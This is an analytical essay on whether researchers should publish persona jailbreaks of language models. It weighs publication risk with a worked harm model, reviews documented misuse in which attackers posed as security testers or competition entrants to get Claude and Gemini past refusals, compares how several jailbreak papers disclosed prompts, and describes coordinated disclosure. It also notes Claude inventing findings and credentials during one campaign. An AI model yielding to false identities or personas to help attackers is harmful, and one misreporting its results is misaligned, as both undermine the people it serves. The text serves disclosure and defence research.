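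Attackers also have to be able to use what they read, and some never read research papers. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a lot of money and skill. Attackers can sometimes use knowledge intended for defense, too. For example, a forger who knows how a detector works knows what to avoid.

Publication makes the most difference to people who are capable enough to apply the method but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone." The zone depends on what the researchers release. An original insight mainly helps experts who could almost have reached it themselves, while working code mainly helps people with less skill, because experts could rebuild it from the paper.

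Even attackers with almost no technical skill can use a finished persona prompt, because they only need to paste it into a chatbot. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar situation in software as the case of the "script kiddie", slang for someone who runs attack programs that other people wrote.

### What defenders gain

How much publication helps defenders also depends on what they would have known without it. A warning does little for a developer who already knows about the problem. If the warning is news, its value depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard that solution is to spread.

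These standards favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a good chance of finding flaws without help, because new ones keep appearing. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think publishing software flaws is reasonable, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

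They contrast this with a weakness in door locks. In 2003, a researcher showed that anyone with one ordinary key to a master-keyed building could work out the master key. The only complete fix was to replace the lock system in each building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing was normal. Nuclear research is more harmful to publish. The design of a uranium centrifuge helps someone who wants to build a bomb, but it doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against one.

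### Why software norms may not carry over to AI

Shevlane and Dafoe expected people to misuse AI mostly by exploiting social habits, which are harder to change than code. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the phone. The fraud worked because people are in the habit of recognising each other by voice.

Automatic detection is only a limited defence. Grover is a fake-news generator built to study the threat. After its detector filtered out the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Detecting cloned voices might also require monitoring ordinary calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

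This argument applies only partly to persona jailbreaks, because the system under attack is software. When a company runs its model on its own servers, it can change the model or add a classifier once, and every user gets the repaired version, just as they would if the company fixed a flaw in its website.

It is less clear that the company has a fix to distribute. A model's ability to play characters comes from pre-training and is mostly used legitimately, so the weakness is closely tied to something people want, as it is with voices on the telephone. A public warning may also be less valuable here because, as Shevlane and Dafoe note, large technology companies are the defenders most likely to make the discovery on their own.

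### A worked example with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic shows how these considerations interact. Every number in this example is invented.

Suppose 100 attackers would use a certain persona jailbreak if they had it. Each makes one attempt a month, 20% of the attempts succeed, and each success does one unit of harm. The company would take 12 months to find and fix the weakness on its own, but only 3 months after a paper appears.

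Let N be the number of attackers, r the share who would have the method anyway, s the success rate and h the harm per success. Let t be the months until repair if the researchers publish, and w the months until repair if they don't. The attackers who depend on the paper are the remaining share, 1 − r, and they do harm until the repair:

$$\text{added harm} = N(1-r) \times s \times h \times t$$

The other attackers lose the use of the method earlier than they otherwise would:

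$$\text{prevented harm} = Nr \times s \times h \times (w-t)$$

If 10% of the attackers would have the method anyway, the other 90 depend on the paper and add 90 × 0.2 × 1 × 3 = 54 units of harm. The 10 who would have it anyway lose nine months of use, which prevents 10 × 0.2 × 1 × 9 = 18 units. Publication then causes a net harm of 36 units. If half of the attackers would have the method anyway, publication adds 30 units and prevents 90, for a net benefit of 60.

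Subtracting the second formula from the first gives

$$\text{net harm} = Nsh\,(t - rw)$$

Publication therefore leaves total harm unchanged when r = t/w. If it shortens the time to repair from 12 months to 3, it reduces harm only when more than a quarter of the attackers would have had the method anyway. The table gives the net harm for other values, where negative numbers mean that publication reduces harm.

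| Attackers who would have the method anyway | Repair 1 month after publication | Repair 3 months after publication | Repair 9 months after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4 | +36 | +156 |
| 25% | −40 | 0 | +120 |
| 50% | −100 | −60 | +60 |

If the researchers tell the company privately and publish only after the repair, attackers who depend on the paper gain nothing. In the 10% case, this removes the 54 units of added harm while keeping the 18 units of prevented harm.

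All this assumes that a repair ends the problem, which is optimistic for personas. Activation capping, for instance, left about two in five of the harmful answers. If the company's repair likewise leaves attackers with 40% of their former success, then over three years with publication, all 100 attackers do full harm for 3 months and reduced harm for 33, a total of 20 × (3 + 0.4 × 33) = 324 units. Without publication, the 50 attackers who would have had the method anyway do full harm for 12 months and reduced harm for 24, a total of 10 × (12 + 0.4 × 24) = 216 units. Publication therefore adds 108 units of harm, whereas with a complete repair it prevented 60. More attackers would probably discover the method on their own during those three years, which would narrow the gap.

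The example also holds the number of attackers fixed, although press coverage may attract new ones. If the coverage attracted 50 people who would not otherwise have tried, they would add 50 × 0.2 × 1 × 3 = 30 units before a repair at three months. The harm per success also varies widely, from an insult to help with a weapon, and developers grade it on severity scales.

### The same example for an open-weight model

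The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. If those copies stay in use for three years, both repair times in the calculation become 36 months. Publication then prevents no harm, because it does not make repair happen sooner. It adds 90 × 0.2 × 1 × 36 = 648 units of harm when 10% of the attackers would have the method anyway, and 360 units when half would. More independent discovery reduces the added harm but cannot make publication beneficial.

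These totals may greatly overstate the paper's importance, because attackers can get the same help by modifying an open-weight model to remove its refusals. In a 2026 New York Times article reprinted by The Indian Express, Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of the AI security company Alice, said that this was very complicated a year earlier and that people could now do it from a phone. If 95 of the 100 attackers would take that route, only 5 depend on the paper, and the added harm falls to 5 × 0.2 × 1 × 36 = 36 units.

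Publishing a persona jailbreak for an open-weight model may therefore do little extra damage, even without a fix. The paper could also help the developer train a more robust successor, a benefit missing from the example. The danger is greater if the prompt also works on closed models, where attackers cannot simply remove the safeguards.

### How easily do people rediscover persona jailbreaks?

These results depend heavily on the share of attackers who would have the method even if it weren't published. For the basic idea of a persona jailbreak, that share is probably high, because users began sharing role-play prompts online within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In a well-known example, users told the model to play a character who could "do anything now". *Do Anything Now* (2023), named after that character, studies jailbreak prompts that ordinary users had written and shared.

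Hobbyists had found that a persona could loosen a chatbot's refusals, and journalists had told the public, before researchers measured the effect of personas at scale. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) cites a CNBC article of 6 February 2023 about a ChatGPT jailbreak. The article appeared before Deshpande and colleagues released their large test of persona-assigned ChatGPT. An old persona jailbreak failed in Shetty and colleagues' tests, which suggests that those early prompts are now mostly of historical interest.

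*Don't Listen To Me* also examines how 92 participants of varied expertise invented jailbreaks, and describes a prototype, built from the findings, that writes jailbreak prompts automatically. A tool like this makes rediscovery easier because its user does not need to think of the prompt.

Other work suggests that many methods can produce similar results. According to The Indian Express, researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing requests as poetry. One of them, Piercosma Bisconti, said almost any change of style could have this effect. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 to draw harmful responses from six models. At least one safety project has produced a jailbreak by accident.

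These researchers are specialists, however, so their success is weaker evidence of what an ordinary criminal would invent. Many people could think of asking a chatbot to play a villain, but far fewer would build a program that searches systematically for the personas that weaken a particular model. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that state-backed propagandists might be able to rebuild a model from a paper even if they couldn't have come up with the idea behind it. The argument that attackers could easily rediscover a method is therefore a stronger reason to publish the general idea than to release a prompt generator.

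### False identities in documented misuse

AI companies sometimes describe how attackers have misused their models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case involving role-play. Anthropic says that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

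The attackers had to get Claude to do work that Anthropic had trained it to avoid. "The key was role-play," Anthropic writes. The attackers claimed to be employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms conducting defensive tests. This was mainly a false identity, since it misled Claude about who its users were. Anthropic also mentions "established personas" in the prompts, so the attackers may have combined false identities with personas. They also split the work into pieces that each looked harmless, so it is hard to say how much the role-play contributed.

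The deception eventually failed when the volume and persistence of the activity triggered detection. Anthropic banned the accounts over the following ten days, notified affected organisations and improved its classifiers. Claude had also exaggerated its findings and invented some, including credentials that did not work. The operation's impact is unknown, according to *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the policy institute IAPS.

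The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published the same month by Google's threat-intelligence group, describes similar cases. In one, an attacker with links to China asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, for help with a system that had already been broken into. Gemini refused at first, but gave information that could help with an intrusion after the attacker claimed to be taking part in a security competition. According to Google, the attacker kept using this excuse for several weeks. An Iranian group similarly claimed to be students or to be writing a paper on cybersecurity.

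Google says the competition questions would have been harmless coming from a real competitor. The company disabled the attackers' accounts and strengthened its classifiers and the model. The Iranian group also made the mistake of pasting in a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the wider campaign. Only a company that monitors its service would have seen this information.

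### Persona prompts in documented misuse

Reports from 2026 describe attackers who also gave the model a persona. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) uses the term "persona-driven jailbreaking" for prompts that told Gemini to act as a senior security specialist. One group looking for weaknesses in network equipment combined such a persona with a false account of its research. Google also analysed PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that asks Gemini how to operate the victim's phone. A fixed prompt in the program gives Gemini a harmless persona to get past the model's safety filters.

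In September 2026, the Israeli news site ynet summarised newer findings from Google that Iranian influence operators had told language models to act as experts, such as an energy-market analyst or a specialist in psychological warfare, while producing political messages.

An expert persona doesn't necessarily defeat a safeguard, since an attacker may use one for the same reason ordinary users do, to get a better answer. The competition case is stronger evidence that a false claim defeated a safeguard, because the model refused to help the attacker before the claim and helped after it. ynet describes the influence operators' personas but no earlier refusal, so it is unclear whether the personas got them help that the model would otherwise have refused.

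Google's May report also says that, through early 2026, attackers had made no breakthrough in bypassing the core security of the most advanced models. They worked hard to get accounts instead, using automated registration and services that pool several accounts. This suggests that account bans hindered them and that a persona prompt alone did not give them dependable access.

The harm attackers do with a model's help depends heavily on how they use it. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the possible impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although better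 detection may explain some of the increase.

The espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 catalogued attack techniques, compared with a median of 16 across all accounts, but several low-risk attackers used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in risk to the software the group built around Claude, which let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another. They found only a weak correlation, 0.28, between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the risk score.

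The weak correlation matters for the Goldilocks zone because, if a model can supply much of the missing expertise, a method for getting past its refusals becomes useful to people who could previously have done little with it. However, the study counts attack techniques rather than jailbreaks, so it doesn't estimate how often role-play was involved.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the espionage group's methods have since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of what the group did. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned of this kind of progression, in which publishing a method leads to work that makes it easier to apply. They recommend judging a line of research by the tools likely to follow from it, even if the first paper is hard to use.

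### Has anyone traced harm to a published paper?

Neither Anthropic's espionage report nor Google's May 2026 report names a research paper as the source of the attackers' role-play. In the competition case, Google's account suggests trial and error. The attacker met a refusal, tried a different story, and appeared to learn from its success. Pretending to have a respectable reason is also much older than language models, so attackers are unlikely to need a research paper to think of it.

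An earlier Google report, as described by Computer Weekly, offers the nearest thing to a counterexample. A state-backed group copied publicly available prompts into Gemini and added its own basic instructions. Gemini provided one piece of code, then refused a follow-up request and declined to help with a tool for overwhelming websites with traffic. The group abandoned the session. This shows that capable attackers sometimes copy public prompts, but not that these prompts came from researchers or used personas. The poor result is consistent with widely known prompts losing their effect, though a single session can't establish that.

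Some attackers read security disclosures. In its September report, Anthropic describes an extortionist who appeared to study targets by collecting bug-bounty submissions, which are reports of software flaws that outsiders send to companies for a reward. Other criminals race to exploit publicly known flaws before organisations install the patches. Both cases involve ordinary software, where a disclosure can identify a specific weakness in a specific product, but they still make it unwise to assume that attackers ignore published research.

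The lack of a case traced to a published method is only weak evidence that publication is harmless. A company can see what people type into its model, but it usually can't tell whether they invented a persona or adapted one from a paper. Anthropic also describes the cases in its September report as the most notable it has found, not as typical misuse, so they provide little evidence about the methods of less ambitious offenders.

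AI companies know even less about how people use open-weight models. ynet reports that a Chinese espionage group installed open models on its victims' cloud computers, outside the monitoring that commercial providers use. If a published persona prompt helped in an operation like that, no AI company would have a record of the conversation.

### Does secrecy leave methods with hoarders?

People who favour publication argue that secrecy does not keep a method from attackers and may only keep it from defenders. According to The Indian Express, some people who discover a jailbreak hoard it so they can use it before AI companies close the loophole. Developers can't repair a weakness they don't know about, and other researchers can't test their own models for it.

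Attackers can also trade what they know. Google's November 2025 report describes a maturing underground market for AI tools that support fraud and hacking. In March 2026, the Japanese technology site @IT reported on one such tool, Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a custom AI for writing malicious software. Google found that it actually combined open-source programs with several commercial models, including Gemini. Customers of such a service don't need to understand jailbreaks or read papers about them.

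In the worked example, hoarding delays the repair of an unpublished weakness because the people who know about it are trying to hide it. If repair without publication takes 24 months instead of 12, and the company still needs only 3 months after publication, the break-even point falls from 25% to 12.5%. Publication would then reduce harm even if only one attacker in five already had the method.

Shevlane and Dafoe answer a similar argument about state-backed propagandists, who may be able to develop dangerous methods without help. They say researchers should consider all wrongdoers, not just the most capable. A method known to five secretive experts can do more damage when it reaches a hundred less skilled people. If only 5% of attackers have the method, publication in the example would still add 36 units of net harm, even with the longer 24-month delay.

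Researchers can also report a method privately to the developer instead of publishing it or staying silent, an option the hoarding argument leaves out. This removes the hoarders' advantage without giving the method to everyone else, but only if the developer listens and can fix the weakness. If the developer ignores the report, threatening to publish may be one of the few ways to apply pressure, and users may need to know that the product is unsafe.

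Even then, a developer may have reasons to leave the weakness in place. The security company LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if users said they were testing its defences. LayerX told Anthropic, but the loophole was still open weeks later, when the New York Times article appeared. Closing it might have stopped some criminals, but could also have prevented companies from using Claude to test their own networks. LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, predicted that a growing number of attacks would eventually force AI companies to change their approach.

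Anthropic has since described a partial answer. Guru and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the company was routing higher-risk security work on its most capable models through a verification programme, so that legitimate defenders could keep using those models. Verification helps against false claims about the user, even well-known ones, but much less against persona prompts.

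## What do researchers publish, and what do they hold back?

Researchers who find a persona jailbreak mostly decide for themselves how much of it to publish. Two teams working on nearly the same problem two years apart made almost opposite choices.

### An outline without the prompts

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write persona prompts, then tested them on three models. The prompts raised the share of answers judged harmful from under 2% to 42.5% on GPT-4, 61.0% on Anthropic's Claude 2 and 35.9% on Vicuna, an open-weight model.

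The paper describes the method in general terms and reports how many prompts the researchers tested and how they graded the answers. It leaves out the prompts and the details of how the researchers made them. Before publishing, the researchers informed the organisations responsible for all three models so that those organisations could act in advance. The researchers also offered to work with others on related safety research and planned to test later versions of the models with the same prompts.

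The team presents the amount of detail it published as a compromise. Other researchers need to know what kinds of weakness leading models have, but too much detail would make the attack easy to copy. The team accepts that someone might misuse the work anyway, because it thinks people have to find a problem before they can fix it, and that it is better to find it through research than through a failure in a product already in use.

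The warning was worth more to OpenAI and Anthropic than to Vicuna's developers, who could not repair copies that people had already downloaded.

Even without the prompts, the paper contains information that an attacker could use. One table gives each model's rate of harmful answers for 43 kinds of request, including insider trading and hacking. The developer or anyone else can see from it where a model is weakest. This is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The researchers did black out some details in sample answers that contained practical instructions.

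### Prompts and code in full

In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to make persona prompts more effective. According to the paper's summary, the resulting prompts cut refusal rates by 50–70% but, used alone, only slightly increased the share of answers judged harmful.

The researchers released nearly everything. Their paper includes their best prompts in full, instructions used in the search, and links to the code and data. In a short impact statement, they acknowledge that malicious people could exploit the methods and say they "firmly believe responsible disclosure of these findings serves the broader AI safety community".

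"Responsible disclosure" normally means telling the affected developer before telling the public. In their impact statement, Zhang and colleagues do not mention telling OpenAI, whose models were the main targets, or anyone else. They seem to use the phrase to mean publication itself. Their argument also doesn't justify everything they published, since an outline would have disclosed the findings too, and they give no separate reason in the statement for printing the exact prompts.

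Defenders also benefited from this openness. Zhang and colleagues tested three simple defences against their own prompts. Adding an instruction not to adopt a bad persona raised GPT-4o's refusal rate on one set of requests from 0.8% to 48.5%, but GPT-4o-mini's only from 1.3% to 5.0%. Without an assigned persona, both models had refused about 99% of those requests. Li and colleagues also reused the paper's templates to build their defence.

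### Benchmarks and attack tools

Researchers who build a benchmark or an attack tool have more to decide about, because they may hold hundreds of prompts and the software that makes them. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, kept back more than Shah and colleagues did. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. They report the difference as a "resilience gap":

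$$RG = NVR_{\text{baseline}} - NVR_{\text{attack}}$$

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of answers that break none of the benchmark's safety rules. It averaged 88.92% for plain requests and 81.35% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

The benchmark's public report gives the categories of harm, the grading rules and the average results, including the finding that role-play attacks were among the most effective. Maple and colleagues withhold the attack prompts, the templates, the code and the list of specific attacks. They reserve the underlying evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. They consulted industry partners and others before deciding what to publish.

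The consortium kept the attacks private for two reasons. It wanted to avoid spreading techniques that people could use, and it wanted to prevent overfitting, which happens when a developer trains a model to pass a particular test without making it safer in general. The second reason would apply even if the attacks were harmless, and it explains why the consortium keeps existing jailbreaks secret even though it invents no new ones.

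*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes a system in which one language model tries, over up to ten rounds, to get harmful answers from another. The system succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts and the descriptions of two of the five test requests, arguing that the exact wording could help attackers more than it would help research. Other researchers can ask for the full material.

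Owiredu-Ashley did not tell the three developers about the results before publication, explaining that the attacks used widely known approaches and revealed no new technical vulnerability. That is hard to reconcile with withholding the prompts. If the exact wording would help an attacker, it would also help a developer reproduce the failure and check a repair. The general approach may be old, but a developer may not know that it still works on the current model.

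*ADVERSA* is also an odd case because it lists the attack-writing model among its releases. Owiredu-Ashley trained this model because, in early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Those refusals were an obstacle for attackers as well as for red teams. Withholding a few finished prompts achieves less if people can get a model that writes new ones. Owiredu-Ashley also promises to release the conversation logs but says that the generated content was not distributed, which isn't entirely consistent.

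Jiahao Yu and colleagues tried controlled access in 2023 with GPTFUZZER, a program that produces variations on human-written jailbreak templates. They told the developers of the closed models beforehand and released the program, but offered the resulting templates only to researchers with verified academic email addresses. A university address is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of what its owner intends to do, and the rule excludes independent researchers.

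Controlled access also depends on recipients not republishing what they receive. Zhang and colleagues print in full what they describe as the best template GPTFUZZER found. They don't say where they obtained it, so it may never have been restricted, but a single reprint would make any restricted template public.

Patrick Chao and colleagues built JailbreakBench (2024) to make attacks public. It includes a shared collection of jailbreak prompts, common code for testing them and a public leaderboard. Shetty and colleagues used its harmful requests in their drunk-language study. Chao and colleagues complained that many earlier studies were impossible to reproduce because researchers had withheld prompts or code, or had relied on commercial models that kept changing. They shared their prompts with leading AI companies before release and judged that the project would do more good than harm.

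The table puts these decisions in order, from the most closed to the most open.

| Work | Attack material released | Attack material held back | Did developers hear first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | General categories of attack | Prompts, templates, code, list of attacks | Industry partners were consulted |
| Shah and colleagues | Outline of the method | Prompts and how the team made them | Yes |
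| GPTFUZZER | Code | Templates, except for verified academics | Yes |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Code and, according to the paper, the attack-writing model | Prompts, two test requests | No |
| JailbreakBench | Prompts and code | Little or nothing | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prompts, code and data | Little or nothing | Not mentioned in the impact statement |

Each project's purpose and the habits of its field seem to explain how much the researchers published at least as well as any estimate of danger does. Researchers didn't hold back more when their attacks were newer. MLCommons published the least even though it used only known techniques, while Zhang and colleagues produced new prompts and published the most.

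### A jailbreak made by accident

Unlike the researchers discussed so far, Rich Barton-Cooper did not know that he was working on attacks. In August 2025 he was at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, developing ways to detect AI agents that secretly work against their users. A detector needs examples to learn from, so he built a program in which one model wrote fictional records of agents misbehaving and another judged whether they were realistic. He planned to publish the code, including the first model's prompt.

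On 9 September he began to wonder whether someone could misuse that prompt. After a few hours of changes, he had turned it into a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. In later tests on 23 models, the nine most vulnerable fully complied with 84–100% of a set of requests about weapons and cyberattacks.

Barton-Cooper kept the prompt private and began reporting it to developers that month, which proved difficult. In 2026 he published a redacted account. He reasoned that a general description would teach attackers little, because every technique involved was already in the research literature, and that the results could help developers and inform the public. Some companies had fixed the weakness, but others had kept releasing new models with it.

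One researcher was unsure how much detail was safe to publish. Publishing results for each model puts pressure on the companies that have done least to protect their models, but it also tells attackers which models to try. He offered a fuller version on request to affected companies and government AI safety institutes.

Barton-Cooper removed parts of the prompt one at a time and measured how much each removal weakened it. He published the measurements but replaced the names of the parts with numbers. Readers can still see that different models depended on different parts, which suggests that a fix for one model may not work for another. Without the names, they can't use the analysis to build an attack or check whether it is correct.

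The original prompt came from defensive work, so a laboratory that reviews only its attack papers would have published it without review. Barton-Cooper advises researchers to ask, before releasing any tool that makes models misbehave, how many changes would turn it into a jailbreak. Persona researchers have reason to ask this too. The ordinary role prompts that Lu and colleagues used to find the assistant axis are probably harmless, but a program that searches for the most harmful roles would need closer review.

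### What withholding costs other researchers

Withholding a prompt stops people from copying it, including other researchers who want to repeat the test. They have to take the success rate on trust.

One paragraph in Shah and colleagues' paper mistakenly swaps the results for Claude 2 and Vicuna. A careful reader can work out which figures are right because the abstract and the main table agree. If they had disagreed, nobody outside the team could have rerun the prompts to find out. Commercial models also change and disappear, so a result that outsiders can't check soon may become impossible for anyone to check.

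Replication matters more for small studies. Owiredu-Ashley ran one conversation for each combination of model and request, and warns that the results do not describe stable properties of the models. Four of the 15 attempts succeeded, a rate of 26.7%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 55%, even if the conversations are treated as independent. Other researchers could narrow that range by repeating the conversations many times, if they had the prompts.

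Outsiders could help explain why three of the larger models in the MLCommons results gave *fewer* unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may really be robust, may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. They also suggest that the automatic graders may have made mistakes.

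A researcher with the templates could test the last explanation by putting harmless requests into them. If a model refused those as well, it would have learned to recognise the templates themselves, and it might also refuse ordinary role-play. Only reviewers approved by MLCommons can run this test on the benchmark's own templates.

Withholding prompts also makes methods harder to compare. Zhang and colleagues describe Shah and colleagues' work as an earlier use of personas in jailbreaks, but leave it out of their comparison with other attacks. They don't explain why, though the missing prompts would have made a faithful comparison hard. They also say the earlier study used 15 predefined persona prompts, when GPT-4 actually generated a new set of 15 for each harmful request. The published outline includes this detail, so withholding the prompts didn't cause the mistake, but seeing them would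 have made it obvious.

A comparison of attacks can be unfair even when its prompts are published. Zhang and colleagues represented GPTFUZZER with a single template. They also allowed each attack only one round of conversation, although some attacks are designed to try again after a refusal. The one-round limit applied to every method, but it probably understated what some of them could do.

### Sharing the evidence without the attack

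Readers can sometimes check a claim about an attack without seeing the attack itself. In many studies the weakest step is grading, and researchers can publish their grading methods at little risk. Shah and colleagues published the instructions for their automatic grader and compared its verdicts with their own on 300 answers. When the grader labeled an answer harmful, it was right 91% of the time, but it missed about a third of the harmful answers. Readers can infer that the true success rates were probably higher than reported.

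Zhang and colleagues' results depended heavily on how answers were graded. With their prompts, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on one set of requests fell from 98.7% to 1.3%, but the share of answers judged harmful rose only from 4.8% to 5.0%. A study that counted every missing refusal as a success would have reported a very large effect, and readers with access to the answers could have corrected it.

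Owiredu-Ashley used three language models as judges, each scoring every answer from 1 to 5, and logged their scores and reasons. The judges agreed on all four successful jailbreaks but often disagreed about whether to give a refusal a 1 or a 2. Records like these let others question the grading without seeing an attack prompt. But the answers can be dangerous if they contain working instructions, so someone has to read and redact them before release.

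Researchers can also share prompts privately. Lu and colleagues tested activation capping on a dataset of persona jailbreaks by Shah and colleagues, so the kind of material that the 2023 paper withheld did eventually reach people building a defence. Private sharing works best for researchers who already know one another. A student without contacts in the field may not know whom to ask, and an independent researcher may not seem trustworthy enough to get a reply.

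Researchers can also publish the prompts later, once developers have withdrawn the models the prompts worked on. By then the prompts may have lost most of their effect, but historians of the field and people who design new tests could still use them. The delay helps less with open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

### When an outline is enough

Withholding prompts protects very little if readers can easily write their own. Shah and colleagues estimate that a person needs one to four hours to write a working persona prompt by hand. The estimate comes from people who had practised, but it suggests that withholding a prompt would delay a skilled attacker by an afternoon at most. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak also took only hours, and everything it used was public.

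Withholding exact prompts hardly hinders experts, but it can still prevent some misuse, because people who rely on copying other people's prompts can do little with an outline.

Better models may weaken this protection. In Shah and colleagues' early trials, the older GPT-3.5 generally failed to write effective persona prompts, but GPT-4 succeeded. They warn that more advanced models could enable greater exploits. An outline that only a specialist could use in 2023 might therefore become useful to a beginner with a stronger model to fill in the details, even if nobody publishes anything more.

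Whether this happens depends on the safeguards of the model the beginner asks for help. GPT-4's refusals in Owiredu-Ashley's trials show that a commercial model can decline to write attacks, at least most of the time, but an open-weight model whose refusals someone has removed will write them. The attack-writing model and the search program therefore seem the hardest parts of the *ADVERSA* and Zhang releases to justify by the reasons the papers give.

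### Is another jailbreak paper worth writing?

In a 2025 essay called *Do Not Write That Jailbreak Paper*, Javier Rando, one of Shah's co-authors, questioned whether researchers should be writing more jailbreak papers at all. His objection is mainly scientific. Researchers already know that people can jailbreak language models, so another method that beats the same models by a few points teaches them little. He compares the field to the competition for higher scores on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. He would rather see work that uncovers new kinds of vulnerability or improves understanding of how these systems fail.

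This changes the balance of risk and benefit, because a paper that adds a slightly stronger attack gives defenders little new understanding, but its prompts may still work well for an attacker. By Rando's standard, the most valuable part of Zhang and colleagues' paper would be an explanation of why seemingly unrelated personas weaken refusals. Their explanation is that the persona draws the model's attention away from the sensitive words in a request, but their evidence is a single worked example on one small model.

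The objection goes too far if it discourages researchers from testing new models with old methods. Developers and customers need to know whether known attacks still work, and the MLCommons benchmark measures this without introducing new attacks.

### What conferences require

Academic conferences influence these choices because researchers need their papers accepted. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, rejects papers before review if they don't include its checklist. In the 2025 version, which Zhang and colleagues reproduce in their paper, authors state whether they give readers enough information to reproduce the main results, make the code and data open, and discuss possible harms.

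The checklist allows authors to withhold some material. They must offer some reasonable way to reproduce or verify their results, such as access to a hosted model or a detailed description. Reviewers cannot reject a paper merely because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new open-source benchmark. Authors may answer "no" to a question if they justify it, although "yes" is generally preferable according to the instructions. The guidance on harms also lists possible precautions, such as restricting access to a model or publishing defences along with attacks.

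One question covers safeguards for releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse". Zhang and colleagues answered that it didn't apply, because they were releasing code, their data came from existing public datasets, and they had no model to release. The answer is defensible on a literal reading, since the question doesn't mention code. But according to the guidance beneath it, "not applicable" means the paper poses no such risks, and their own impact statement says that malicious people could exploit the methods. The evolved prompts also weren't in any existing dataset. Zhang and colleagues would have had to explain their choice if the question had named prompts and attack software.

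USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, tightened its rules for 2025. It requires papers to discuss ethics and expects authors to share their code, data and other research materials by default, or explain in the paper why they cannot. This default favours openness more than the NeurIPS checklist does, which suits a field where publishing a software flaw usually leads to a patch. If a persona jailbreak has no complete fix, authors would have to use the exception and say which materials they are withholding and why.

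That explanation could be more useful than a general promise to act responsibly, because reviewers can question it. For example, they might ask whether a whole dataset is dangerous or only a few of its prompts, and whether the authors could release the graded answers instead.

Conference rules often apply too late to control the release, because many machine-learning researchers post their papers online before peer review. A conference can then reject the paper or ask for changes, but it cannot recover prompts that people have already copied.

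## Whom can a researcher tell before publishing?

Researchers who find a persona jailbreak can try to warn the developer before publishing, but whether the developer accepts such reports depends on the company and the kind of harm. In August 2026, Anthropic accepted reports from anyone about jailbreaks that made its Fable 5 model help with cyberattacks. Anthropic and OpenAI also accepted reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only from people who had joined a programme and agreed to keep their findings secret. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

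*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives the fullest description of these channels. Rich Barton-Cooper is the researcher who built a universal jailbreak by accident. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for governments and developers, including OpenAI. Both write as people who report jailbreaks, so the companies might describe some of the exchanges differently.

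### Coordinated disclosure in software

Software researchers handle this through coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor that maintains the program. The two agree on an embargo, a period in which neither makes the flaw public. The vendor repairs the program, and then one or both publish an advisory that tells users what was wrong and how to get the repaired version. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, during which researchers could still share their findings privately with other affected parties.

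When a flaw affects several vendors, a researcher can report it to a coordinator, so that no single vendor can suppress the finding indefinitely. CERT/CC, at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has filled this role since 1988. It accepts reports, coordinates repairs among the vendors and helps to arrange the embargo and the advisory.

A fixed end date gives a slow vendor a reason to hurry, but vendors can only work so fast. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a thread on a security mailing list, Stanley (2026) writes as a coordinator for large open-source projects that keep nothing under embargo for more than 90 days. He says the projects' processes are "bursting at the seams" because so many reports are now coming in.

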